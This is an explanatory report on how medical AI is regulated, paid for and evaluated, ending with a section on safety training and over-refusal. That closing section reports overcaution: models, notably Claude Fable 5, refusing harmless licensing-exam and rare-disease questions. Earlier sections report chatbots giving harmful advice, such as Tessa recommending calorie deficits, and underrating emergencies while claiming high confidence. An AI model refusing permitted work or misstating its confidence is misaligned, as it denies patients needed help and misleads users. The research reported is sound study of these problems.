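Some decision aids are regulated as medical devices and others aren't. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software out of the definition of a device, as DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) explains. To qualify, a decision aid must serve health professionals and not patients, must not analyse medical images, and must let the professional check the reasons for its advice. A program that warns about a clash between two drugs and displays the rule behind the warning can qualify, but one that reads X-rays can't, even if it gives clear reasons for its results. The requirement for reasons can be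 hard for modern AI to meet. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* warns that the more a program is a "black box" to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to call it a device.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on low-risk wellness products. Marty Makary, then commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Neither document mentions AI, and the agency did not ask for public comment first, according to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Chambers reports that the revision took certain wearables and decision-support functions out of device regulation. Guidance isn't legally binding, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out, so a later commissioner could reverse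 the revision. If review was holding these tools back, they should eventually spread faster than similar tools that still need it.

### How many devices pass, and how long it takes

The FDA had authorised 1,614 AI devices by the end of June 2026, or 1,195 if versions of the same product are counted once, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). The annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Approvals of all medical devices stayed at about 950 a quarter over the same period, according to *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), so the rise in AI devices was not part of a general increase. It probably came from better technology and more firms applying. Review has therefore allowed rapid growth, although these counts can't show how many more products firms would have submitted without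 it.

Most FDA reviews of AI devices take months. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a count by the consultancy Innolitics, put the median for an ordinary 510(k) at 170.5 days in the second quarter of 2026. The median was 29 days for a shorter form of 510(k), meant for firms changing their own cleared devices. The quarter's two De Novo devices took 328 and 485 days. AI devices seem to take a few weeks longer to clear than comparable conventional ones, with medians of 133 and 106 days according to BCG, another consultancy. Industry executives and FDA sources blamed the gap partly on a shortage of staff who could review software.

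Waiting times vary widely. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* reports that, among AI devices authorised up to 2024, individual 510(k) clearances took from 7 to 722 days. A start-up that must pay its staff for two years instead of four months while it waits may not survive.

A slow first review can also open the way for later devices. Of the 40 AI devices that came through De Novo, 22 created categories in which other devices later received 510(k) clearance. Alshahrani counted 181 of these later clearances, or about eight per category.

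Approval rules can also limit what a product does when it reaches patients, which review times don't measure. In May 2024, 55 policymakers, doctors, developers and patient advocates met at Stanford University to discuss the rules for medical AI. A developer must submit evidence for each thing its software can diagnose. Stanford HAI's *Pathways to Governing AI Technologies in Healthcare* (2024) reports that this is not commercially feasible for a program that detects hundreds of abnormalities on a chest X-ray. Global firms may therefore sell a version with fewer functions in the United States. Harrison.ai made the same complaint when it asked for an exemption.

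### Clearance is not use

Insurance claims can show whether doctors use AI after it reaches the market. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the claims of about 16 million privately insured American adults from 2018 to 2023. They found that AI software was used in the care of 8,272 people, about one in 1,900. Most of the other patients probably didn't need the tests involved, so the low share doesn't mean that doctors rejected the software.

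One type of analysis, which estimates from a heart scan how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow, made up 75% of the 14,133 uses. All the other services in the study, including software for eye disease, lung cancer and liver scans, made up the remaining quarter. Total use did grow quickly, from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023.

Claims don't include AI that nobody bills for separately, such as software inside a scanner or a program that a hospital installs on its own system. The gap is large because about a quarter of the FDA's AI authorisations are for imaging machines. Real use is therefore higher than the claims show, perhaps much higher.

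The table shows what happened to radiologists' Medicare claims for AI software, using figures from Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*. The middle column is the total minus the figures for 2018 and 2023.

| | 2018 | 2019–2022 | 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI services submitted | 1,507 | 28,299 | 53,586 | 83,392 |
| Services Medicare paid for | 424 | 22,097 | 17,014 | 39,535 |
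| Share paid | 28% | 78% | 32% | 47% |

Radiologists received $8 million and missed out on $16.4 million. The heart-scan analysis accounted for 91% of the services that Medicare paid for. The share paid fell steeply in 2023 as submissions rose sharply, but the data don't include the reasons for refusals. Billing codes may partly explain them. Many new AI services have only temporary codes, which let a hospital record the service but don't guarantee payment, according to *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*. The heart-scan analysis has since gained a permanent code.

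Radiologists kept submitting claims despite the refusals, so lack of payment does not stop use immediately, but it does make a product hard to sell. The review *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* counted only 16 AI procedures with their own billing codes and called financing "the gatekeeper" of clinical adoption.

Participants at the Stanford workshop instead emphasised that hospitals were slow to adopt the close to 900 AI devices the FDA had by then cleared, because they had too little information to choose between them. This was the view of a selected group, not a measurement, but the FDA's own documents support it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries of 691 devices. Fewer than half gave the size of the test sample, 18% listed where the testing took place, and six devices had a randomised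 trial. A rural hospital with mostly elderly patients often couldn't tell whether anyone had tested the software on similar patients. Evidence about effects on patients is even scarcer, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026).

The FDA's rules may slow adoption by demanding too little of firms, as Carpenter and colleagues' theory would predict. Each hospital then has to pay for its own checks. Workshop participants wanted firms to share more test data during clearance, which would spare hospitals some of that work without requiring a new trial.

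### How fast exempt tools spread

According to Chambers, ambient scribes went from small pilots to mass deployment across major American health systems in barely two years. Chambers gives no adoption rate for them, but the wide use Falk reports among Canadian physicians is consistent with this. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of responding doctors used some kind of AI at work, more than twice the share in 2023. The survey counts doctors, so it isn't directly comparable with the claims data, which count patients.

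Not needing review must have helped scribes, but they had other advantages. The doctor who uses one benefits the same day. In a study Chambers cites, which covered several health systems, burnout among users fell from about 52% to 39% after thirty days. A scribe also needs no billing code, because it saves time that the hospital already pays for. And the doctor can read the note and correct it. Software that looks for cancer on a scan has few of these advantages. Even if scribes had needed a 510(k), a review of the recent median length would have delayed them by less than six months, plus the time their makers took to gather evidence.

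Scribes have also spread despite lawsuits. Patients have filed proposed class actions against large California health systems, alleging that scribes recorded consultations without the consent state law requires.

### Has the AI Act slowed medical devices in Europe?

In Europe, AI-specific rules are added to those for medical devices and data protection. Walder Wyss' *The EU AI Act Is Adding a New Layer of Regulation* (2026) calls the result a "regulatory lasagne". While the AI Act was still a proposal, COCIR, a trade body for makers of medical imaging and health software, predicted serious delays. Its *Impact of proposed AIA on patients, clinicians, and medical device industry* forecast that European assessments of AI devices would take three times longer than American ones and that compliance costs would rise by 30% to 40%.

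COCIR does not explain how it calculated either figure, and its members would bear the costs. The comparison with the United States is also weak evidence about the Act's effect, because European assessments could be slower for other reasons, including the stricter device rules of 2017. The cost forecast is more useful because it estimates what the Act would add to existing European costs. COCIR's most specific complaint was that the proposal used different definitions from device law and set conflicting requirements. A firm could have to do the same work twice with no gain in safety.

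Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, looked for early signs of harm by comparing AI device approvals, new patents and venture capital funding before and after the Act's announcement, using six years of data. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that average values in OECD data differed between EU and non-EU countries.

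This counts against the idea that the prospect of regulation alone drove firms out of Europe, but it isn't a test of COCIR's forecast. The announcement imposed no duties, so a device that came up for approval the following year faced no new AI requirements. Approvals and patents also reflect work that began years earlier. Some firms might have hurried products to market to beat the new rules, which would hide a loss of interest among others. With few devices and only six years of data, a modest effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

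Venture funding should change first, because investors try to anticipate costs. The OECD figures were probably the funding data, since the study's other sources cover approvals and patents. So the exception may be in the measure most likely to show an early effect, although a difference in averages doesn't show that the Act was the cause.

The EU AI Act's duties for medical devices have not yet taken effect. Devices that need an outside certifier's assessment originally had until August 2027 to comply, according to Tandem Health's *EU AI Act explained*. The postponement that gave exam-scoring systems until December 2027 moved the date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Researchers will need several years of data after that to measure the Act's effect on approvals.

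### Why Woebot closed

Alison Darcy, a clinical psychologist, launched the chatbot Woebot in 2017. Its conversations were based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Her company raised $123 million, and the app had users in 120 countries, according to New Atlas' *Therapy shock*. It was available without a prescription, and according to a notice in DiMe's *Woebot Case Study*, the FDA had neither evaluated nor cleared it. In 2021 the FDA gave a separate product for postnatal depression a "breakthrough" designation, which brings closer contact with reviewers and a faster review but is not an approval.

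The company shut the app down on 30 June 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. That problem began before the company tried to add generative AI. When it did, it found that the FDA had published no guidance on how to test products built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Cheaper requirements would have addressed the first problem but not the lack of guidance. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that would avoid the FDA.

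The founder's explanation for the closure is not independent evidence, and the app had operated for eight years without approval. Approval would probably have brought in income, since insurers are more likely to pay for an authorised treatment than for a wellness app. On that reading, Woebot failed because it could not afford the approval that would have helped it get paid. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, reports the company's exploratory randomised trial of a generative version, so the company was able to run tests, but it could not know whether the FDA would accept such evidence.

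In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression (Orrick, *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression*, 2025). By 29 September 2026 the agency had still issued no guidance on such products and had authorised no generative AI for mental health, according to Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026). In August it had asked for views on generative AI in medicine generally (Reuter, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, 2026). The agency did clear Motivista, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, in July 2026. Motivista is not a conversational AI, so more predictable kinds of mental health software can be cleared.

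Meanwhile, people in distress turn to ChatGPT and other general chatbots, which have not gone through FDA review. Clinicians helped design Woebot, and it had tight guardrails. If Darcy's account is right, the rules took this more controlled product off the market while the general chatbots stayed available.

Not every closure of this kind is a loss. The founder of Yara AI, another therapy app, shut it down after deciding it was too dangerous for people with serious mental illness. The company had already run out of money, but he told Fortune (2025) that his safety concerns made him reluctant to approach an interested investor. A premarket review might have found the same dangers before anyone used the app, or stopped him from building it.

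### Which obstacle matters most?

No study has measured approval, payment, integration, liability and evidence for the same set of products, so any ranking of these factors involves judgement. The ranking also depends on the type of product.

Payment is probably the largest obstacle to narrow diagnostic software for reading scans reaching patients. The FDA clears hundreds of these products a year, usually within months, yet one heart-scan analysis that insurers pay for accounts for most billed use. Weak evidence is probably the second-largest obstacle, but it is hard to separate from payment because insurers are reluctant to pay for products of unproven value. If approval required better evidence, a firm might wait longer for clearance but get paid sooner.

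Chambers lists poor links between computer systems and the need to train staff among the causes of slow deployment. Small and rural providers adopt AI later than large ones, as their money, infrastructure and capacity for oversight allow. According to HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026), the European Union's own AI strategy names similar barriers in healthcare: limited data, uneven infrastructure, health professionals' poor knowledge of AI, and lack of trust. The list doesn't include regulation, but the institutions that wrote the rules had little reason to include it.

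For this software, approval probably ranks below all three. Liability is the hardest to rank. Malpractice insurance may not cover claims involving AI, which could deter a cautious hospital, but scribes spread rapidly despite lawsuits.

Approval becomes the first obstacle for generative AI that treats patients directly and for programs that detect hundreds of conditions at once. A firm can't seek payment for a treatment it isn't authorized to sell, and without guidance it doesn't know what evidence to collect. These products could also do the most for patients with no specialist nearby, so the small share of medical AI that approval holds back may include some of the most valuable.

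## Did patients gain or lose where medical AI was used with few checks?

Researchers have now studied the results of some medical AI tools that skipped approval or passed it on thin evidence. Several failed badly. Others improved the care that clinicians recorded, but in a randomised trial of almost 10,000 patients in Kenya, people recovered about equally often with and without an AI second opinion.

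### A sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best if it starts early. Epic, a company whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, built a model that scans those records and alerts staff when a patient seems to be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had the model before researchers outside the company published a large test of it.

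In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients, covering 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), according to a summary from the NHLBI, the US heart and lung institute. It still raised an alert for 18% of patients, and on those figures only about one alert in eight was correct.

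Doctors and nurses were also looking for sepsis, so patients the model missed could still be treated. In 183 cases the model flagged a patient whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, so it could have helped some people. But staff would have had to deal with thousands of false alarms to find them. Wong and colleagues didn't compare hospitals with and without the model, so their study can't show whether patients did better or worse overall.

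Epic had tested the model itself, using a different definition of sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and wasn't the one that matters to patients. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2022 that Epic had rebuilt the model, adopted a more widely accepted definition and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

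### Tessa, a chatbot that changed after its trial

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put a chatbot called Tessa on its website in February 2022, alongside its human-staffed helpline. *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) describes what happened next. In March 2023, just after the helpline staff had formed a union, NEDA told them it would close the helpline and move its services to Tessa. On 29 May, the activist Sharon Maxwell posted evidence that Tessa was recommending calorie deficits and weekly weigh-ins, which can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA suspended the chatbot the next day. The helpline still closed, so people looking for support lost both services.

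Tessa had better evidence than most health chatbots. A randomised trial of about 700 women, published in 2022, found that the original scripted version reduced their worries about weight and shape. Reddy and Reddy describe Tessa as scripted throughout and infer that someone changed its content, or its supplier updated it, without a proper review. NPR reported in June 2023 that the supplier had added generative AI and that NEDA said it had never approved the change. On either account, the trial gave users little protection because they were no longer getting the version researchers had tested.

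Nobody knows how many people followed the advice. The public found out about it because one user took screenshots, and NEDA had no system that caught the problem first.

### Recalls of devices with little clinical evidence

Regulators don't prevent such failures if they require little clinical evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, according to MedTech Dive. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and devices with no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

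Two other analyses also link missing clinical studies to recalls. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. Manufacturers had reported clinical performance studies for 30% of the recalled devices, compared with 56% of the whole group. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found a higher risk of recall for devices without clinical studies, but identified few devices that had formally left the market.

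A software recall often means that the maker sends out a correction, and it doesn't show that a patient was injured. Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made most of the recalled devices. Those companies may sell more devices, which gives users more chances to notice a fault. A firm that skips clinical testing may also be careless in other ways, so requiring the testing might prevent fewer recalls than these figures suggest.

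### Can a chatbot recognise an emergency?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public. No clinician sees the advice before the patient does. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases in 16 versions each, varying details such as the patient's race or whether relatives had played down the symptoms. Three doctors had decided how urgent each case was. The chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to cases that clearly needed the emergency department.

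That figure is a poor guide to how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general. All 64 responses came from four cases covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, the chatbot made no such error.

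The format of the test also affects the measured failure rate. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues ran the same cases through six general-purpose models. The table shows how often the models recommended care that was not urgent enough in the four emergency cases.

| How the case was put | How the model had to answer | Emergencies rated too low |
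|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | In its own words | 50% |

Every error in the last row was advice to get same-day care, which the scorers ranked below going to the emergency department immediately. The effect was reversed in a separate test on an asthma case, where three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of responses when they had to pick a letter and in all responses when they could answer freely. A regulator setting a pass mark for triage would first have to choose the answer format, and a bad choice could fail a safe product or pass a dangerous one.

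Newer models still make dangerous mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%, though each percentage is based on only 50 responses. Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot such errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 cases in which a chatbot underrated a psychiatric emergency, and the chatbot rated its confidence as high in every one.

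OpenAI had built in a guardrail, a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared inconsistently. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 responses when the message also included normal blood test results, even though the danger to the patient was the same.

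### What people do with the advice

These tests leave out the user, who has to describe the problem and decide what to do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as the sudden headache of a brain haemorrhage. Some participants consulted one of three chatbots, chosen at random. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

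The models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario. People using those models named one less than 35% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher than theirs. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do next, and most people in both chose wrongly.

Transcripts help explain the gap. In 16 of 30 conversations researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, and a patient in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully or might be too frightened to do so.

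Developers do test these products voluntarily. Google staff describe their methods in Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*: exam-style questions, automated grading by other AI models and expert review. They acknowledge that exam questions can't show how a model performs in real use, and recommend usability testing before broad release. Bean and colleagues' results support that advice. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while people using it on the matching scenario scored below 20%.

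### An AI second opinion in Kenya

The best evidence that patients gained comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red alert for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but may ignore the advice.

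*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

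Most of the gain came after Penda coached its staff. In the first month, clinicians often ignored red alerts, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda then sped up the software, appointed colleagues to champion it and showed each clinician how often they left a serious problem unresolved.

Penda didn't have to pass a premarket review, but before releasing the tool it audited 100 cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe advice. Kenya's Ministry of Health and an ethics committee approved the study, and Penda investigated reports of harm during the study. The results are therefore better evidence about careful, monitored use than about use without checks. There is also reason for some caution, because OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and chose the doctors who rated the notes.

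### Better notes or healthier patients?

In follow-up calls for the same study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial that measured patients' health directly, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, they estimated fewer failures with AI, but the plausible range, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, included no difference.

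Experts again judged the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with AI. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. No serious harm was traced to the tool. It cost about four cents per patient, and average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

About 98% of patients recovered in either group, which left little room for improvement. Penda's standards were already high, and 14 days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure. Such a trial would also be very unlikely to detect rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician, Njeri, says she would have missed a child's heart defect without the tool. One such case hardly changes an average, and neither does a rare death caused by bad advice. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would take more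 than 100,000 patients.

Better notes might also make care look more improved than it was. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Community health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients and then revised it after feedback from a language model. To protect the patients, a doctor separately examined and treated each one. For 491 of them, the doctor also compared the two plans without knowing which had AI help.

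Academics who only read a sample of the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With AI, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. In the Penda studies, reviewers also judged the quality of care by reading notes, so some of the measured gain may reflect better notes rather than better care.

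The Nigerian study also casts doubt on human oversight as a safeguard. The health workers had been told that the AI might be wrong, and they followed about a third of its recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

### Do AI scribes help patients?

Trials of note-taking tools have mostly measured benefits to doctors. In a trial published in 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two ambient scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time spent on each note by about 10% relative to the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors reported occasional clinically significant errors in the notes and one mild safety incident. Agweyu and colleagues also cite a small Japanese trial in which notes drafted by a language model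 and checked by a clinician were better than notes the clinician wrote alone, and no less accurate.

Patients may gain if a doctor is less tired or looks at them instead of a screen, but these trials didn't test whether patients' health improved. If a tired doctor checks the AI's draft but doesn't notice that it leaves out an allergy, another doctor may prescribe the wrong drug months later, after a short trial has ended.

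### Breast screening in Sweden, tested before wide use

Sweden moved more slowly with AI for mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

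The final results, published in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which are found between a normal screening result and the next appointment and include cancers that the radiologists missed. The rates in the table come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The accuracy figures come from the trial's Lancet paper, as summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service.

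| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening also detected 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening, and the results showed that it was no worse. The widely reported 12% fall in interval cancers is less certain than the other results, because it reflects a difference of 11 cases that could easily be due to chance. The trial does not show that fewer women died. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary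 treatment.

The software was already on sale, so the trial produced much more evidence than its maker needed to sell it. The trial began in 2021, and women outside it waited almost five years for the final results. Two radiologists still read their scans, which limited what they lost by waiting. Many Swedish regions have now started using AI in screening, with evidence that hospitals lacked when they turned on Epic's sepsis model.

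### What would patients have had otherwise?

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, while the average in the OECD's mostly rich member countries is 3.9. A tool that would add little in a Swedish hospital could help a great deal in a rural African clinic, but the Nigerian results are a reason not to assume it will. Even when Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the doctor had noted, its feedback closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's. They also cite a large randomised trial in which adding one doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria improved patients' health. A government that bought AI instead of hiring doctors could leave patients worse off, much as NEDA did when it replaced its helpline.

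Humans do not always perform well, though. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared ratings of how urgently children in an emergency department needed care. Nurses agreed with the doctors in 53% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76% and Grok 3 in 47%. Replacing a nurse's first assessment with AI could improve or worsen triage, depending on the model.

When someone uses a chatbot at home, the effect of an error depends on what they would have done without the chatbot. Suppose it tells a person with a severe asthma attack to see a doctor tomorrow. Someone who was about to call an ambulance may die if they follow that advice, while someone who had planned to wait a week would get care sooner. Bean and colleagues' participants could all search the internet and lived in a country with a national health service, so their results are weak evidence about people who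 have a phone but no doctor within reach. For those people, even imperfect advice might be an improvement.

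## Does training AI models for safety make them less useful in medicine?

A medical chatbot can harm a patient by giving dangerous advice, refusing to answer, or leaving out something the patient needs to know. Safety training is meant to prevent dangerous advice, but it could make refusals and omissions more common. Current tests suggest that it need not make a model worse at medicine. The clearest losses come when models refuse harmless questions, and many of these refusals seem to stem from safeguards against biological weapons rather than from caution about medical advice.

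### How safety training changes an answer

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to behave as an assistant. People, or another AI model, judge its answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more common. If the judges penalise dangerous answers heavily and unhelpful ones hardly at all, the model scores best by withholding help. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) compares this to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests for fear of lawsuits. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties, 93% said they practised defensive medicine.

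Models limit their answers to different degrees. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from a direct answer, through hedging and plain refusal, to a shutdown in which the model rejects even safe related requests and may scold the user. A disclaimer does little harm because the reader still gets the information. Advice to see a doctor is often right, but it doesn't help someone who has just said that no doctor will see them.

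Developers also add filters that check the question before the model answers or the answer before the user sees it. A filter can block an answer the model would have given, and the developer can loosen the filter without retraining the model. Users usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

### What is the alignment tax?

Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend and in people's interest. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax, the usefulness lost in the process, as a subtraction:

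alignment tax = score on general tests before safety training − score afterwards

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on the safety tax to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The trained models were also more truthful and somewhat less toxic. Their scores fell on some standard language tests, but mixing in some of the original training data recovered much of the loss. The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that small models lost ability after such training, while larger ones kept or improved theirs.

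These studies show that the same training can make a model both safer and more useful. But a model that hasn't been trained as an assistant often continues the user's text instead of following instructions, so almost any assistant training makes it more helpful. The results therefore don't show how the safety part of the training alone affects usefulness.

Later measurements vary. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that safety tuning lowered GPT-4's score on medical questions by three to five percentage points. Safety training can also disrupt models that reason step by step, and training a model to reason can weaken its safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other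 rises.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared 26 models on cultural knowledge. Safety-trained models refused sensitive questions more often than raw models, but the answers they did give were more accurate on average. They may have refused the questions they would have got wrong, which would raise their average accuracy. Even so, the results suggest that safety training suppressed answers rather than erased knowledge.

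### How often do models refuse medical questions?

Outright refusals are rare in most medical tests. In *HealMed* (2026), which asked four models open-ended medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate, at 0.44%. It refused 2% of questions in Zulu and none in English. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations, and only two refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, most of which were about psychiatric drugs or involved users who wrote as clinicians, and Claude Fable 5 refused three.

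By contrast, when Okonkwo and colleagues gave Fable 5 eight sets of biomedical test questions, it refused at least 8% of the questions in each of six sets. The table compares its results on the four text-only sets with those of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model also from Anthropic.

| Test | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5 correct, all questions | Fable 5 correct, answered questions | Opus 4.8 correct, all questions |
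|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| Questions on research abstracts | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Specialist exams | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| Rare diseases, right diagnosis ranked first | 99.4% | 0.4% | Too few to judge | 27.4% |

Refusing the hardest questions doesn't explain Fable 5's licensing exam result. Of the 258 questions it refused or got wrong, the three other models in the study all answered 215 correctly. Most of its refusals on the exam concerned basic science that medical students learn before they treat patients. In the rare-disease test, it refused nearly all cases of inherited metabolic disorders in children. Rewording the request recovered only 9% of the refused cases.

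The cause of the refusals is unclear. Anthropic describes a filter for biology that could help someone make a weapon, but ordinary exam questions and childhood diseases don't fit that description. The company also says that an older model takes over blocked requests, which didn't happen in these tests. Most refusals on the specialist exams contained no text, and a few contained blocked clinical reasoning. This suggests that a filter stopped the answers, rather than that the model had learned to decline. If so, Anthropic could fix the problem without making the model less safe in other ways. It has since released newer versions, which may refuse less.

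High refusal rates can also reflect how researchers define refusal. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o "over-refused" at least 59 of 60 cancer treatments that had supporting evidence but needed a specialist's review. The count covers treatments the model put in the wrong category, including any it rated too favourably, which is the opposite of excessive caution.

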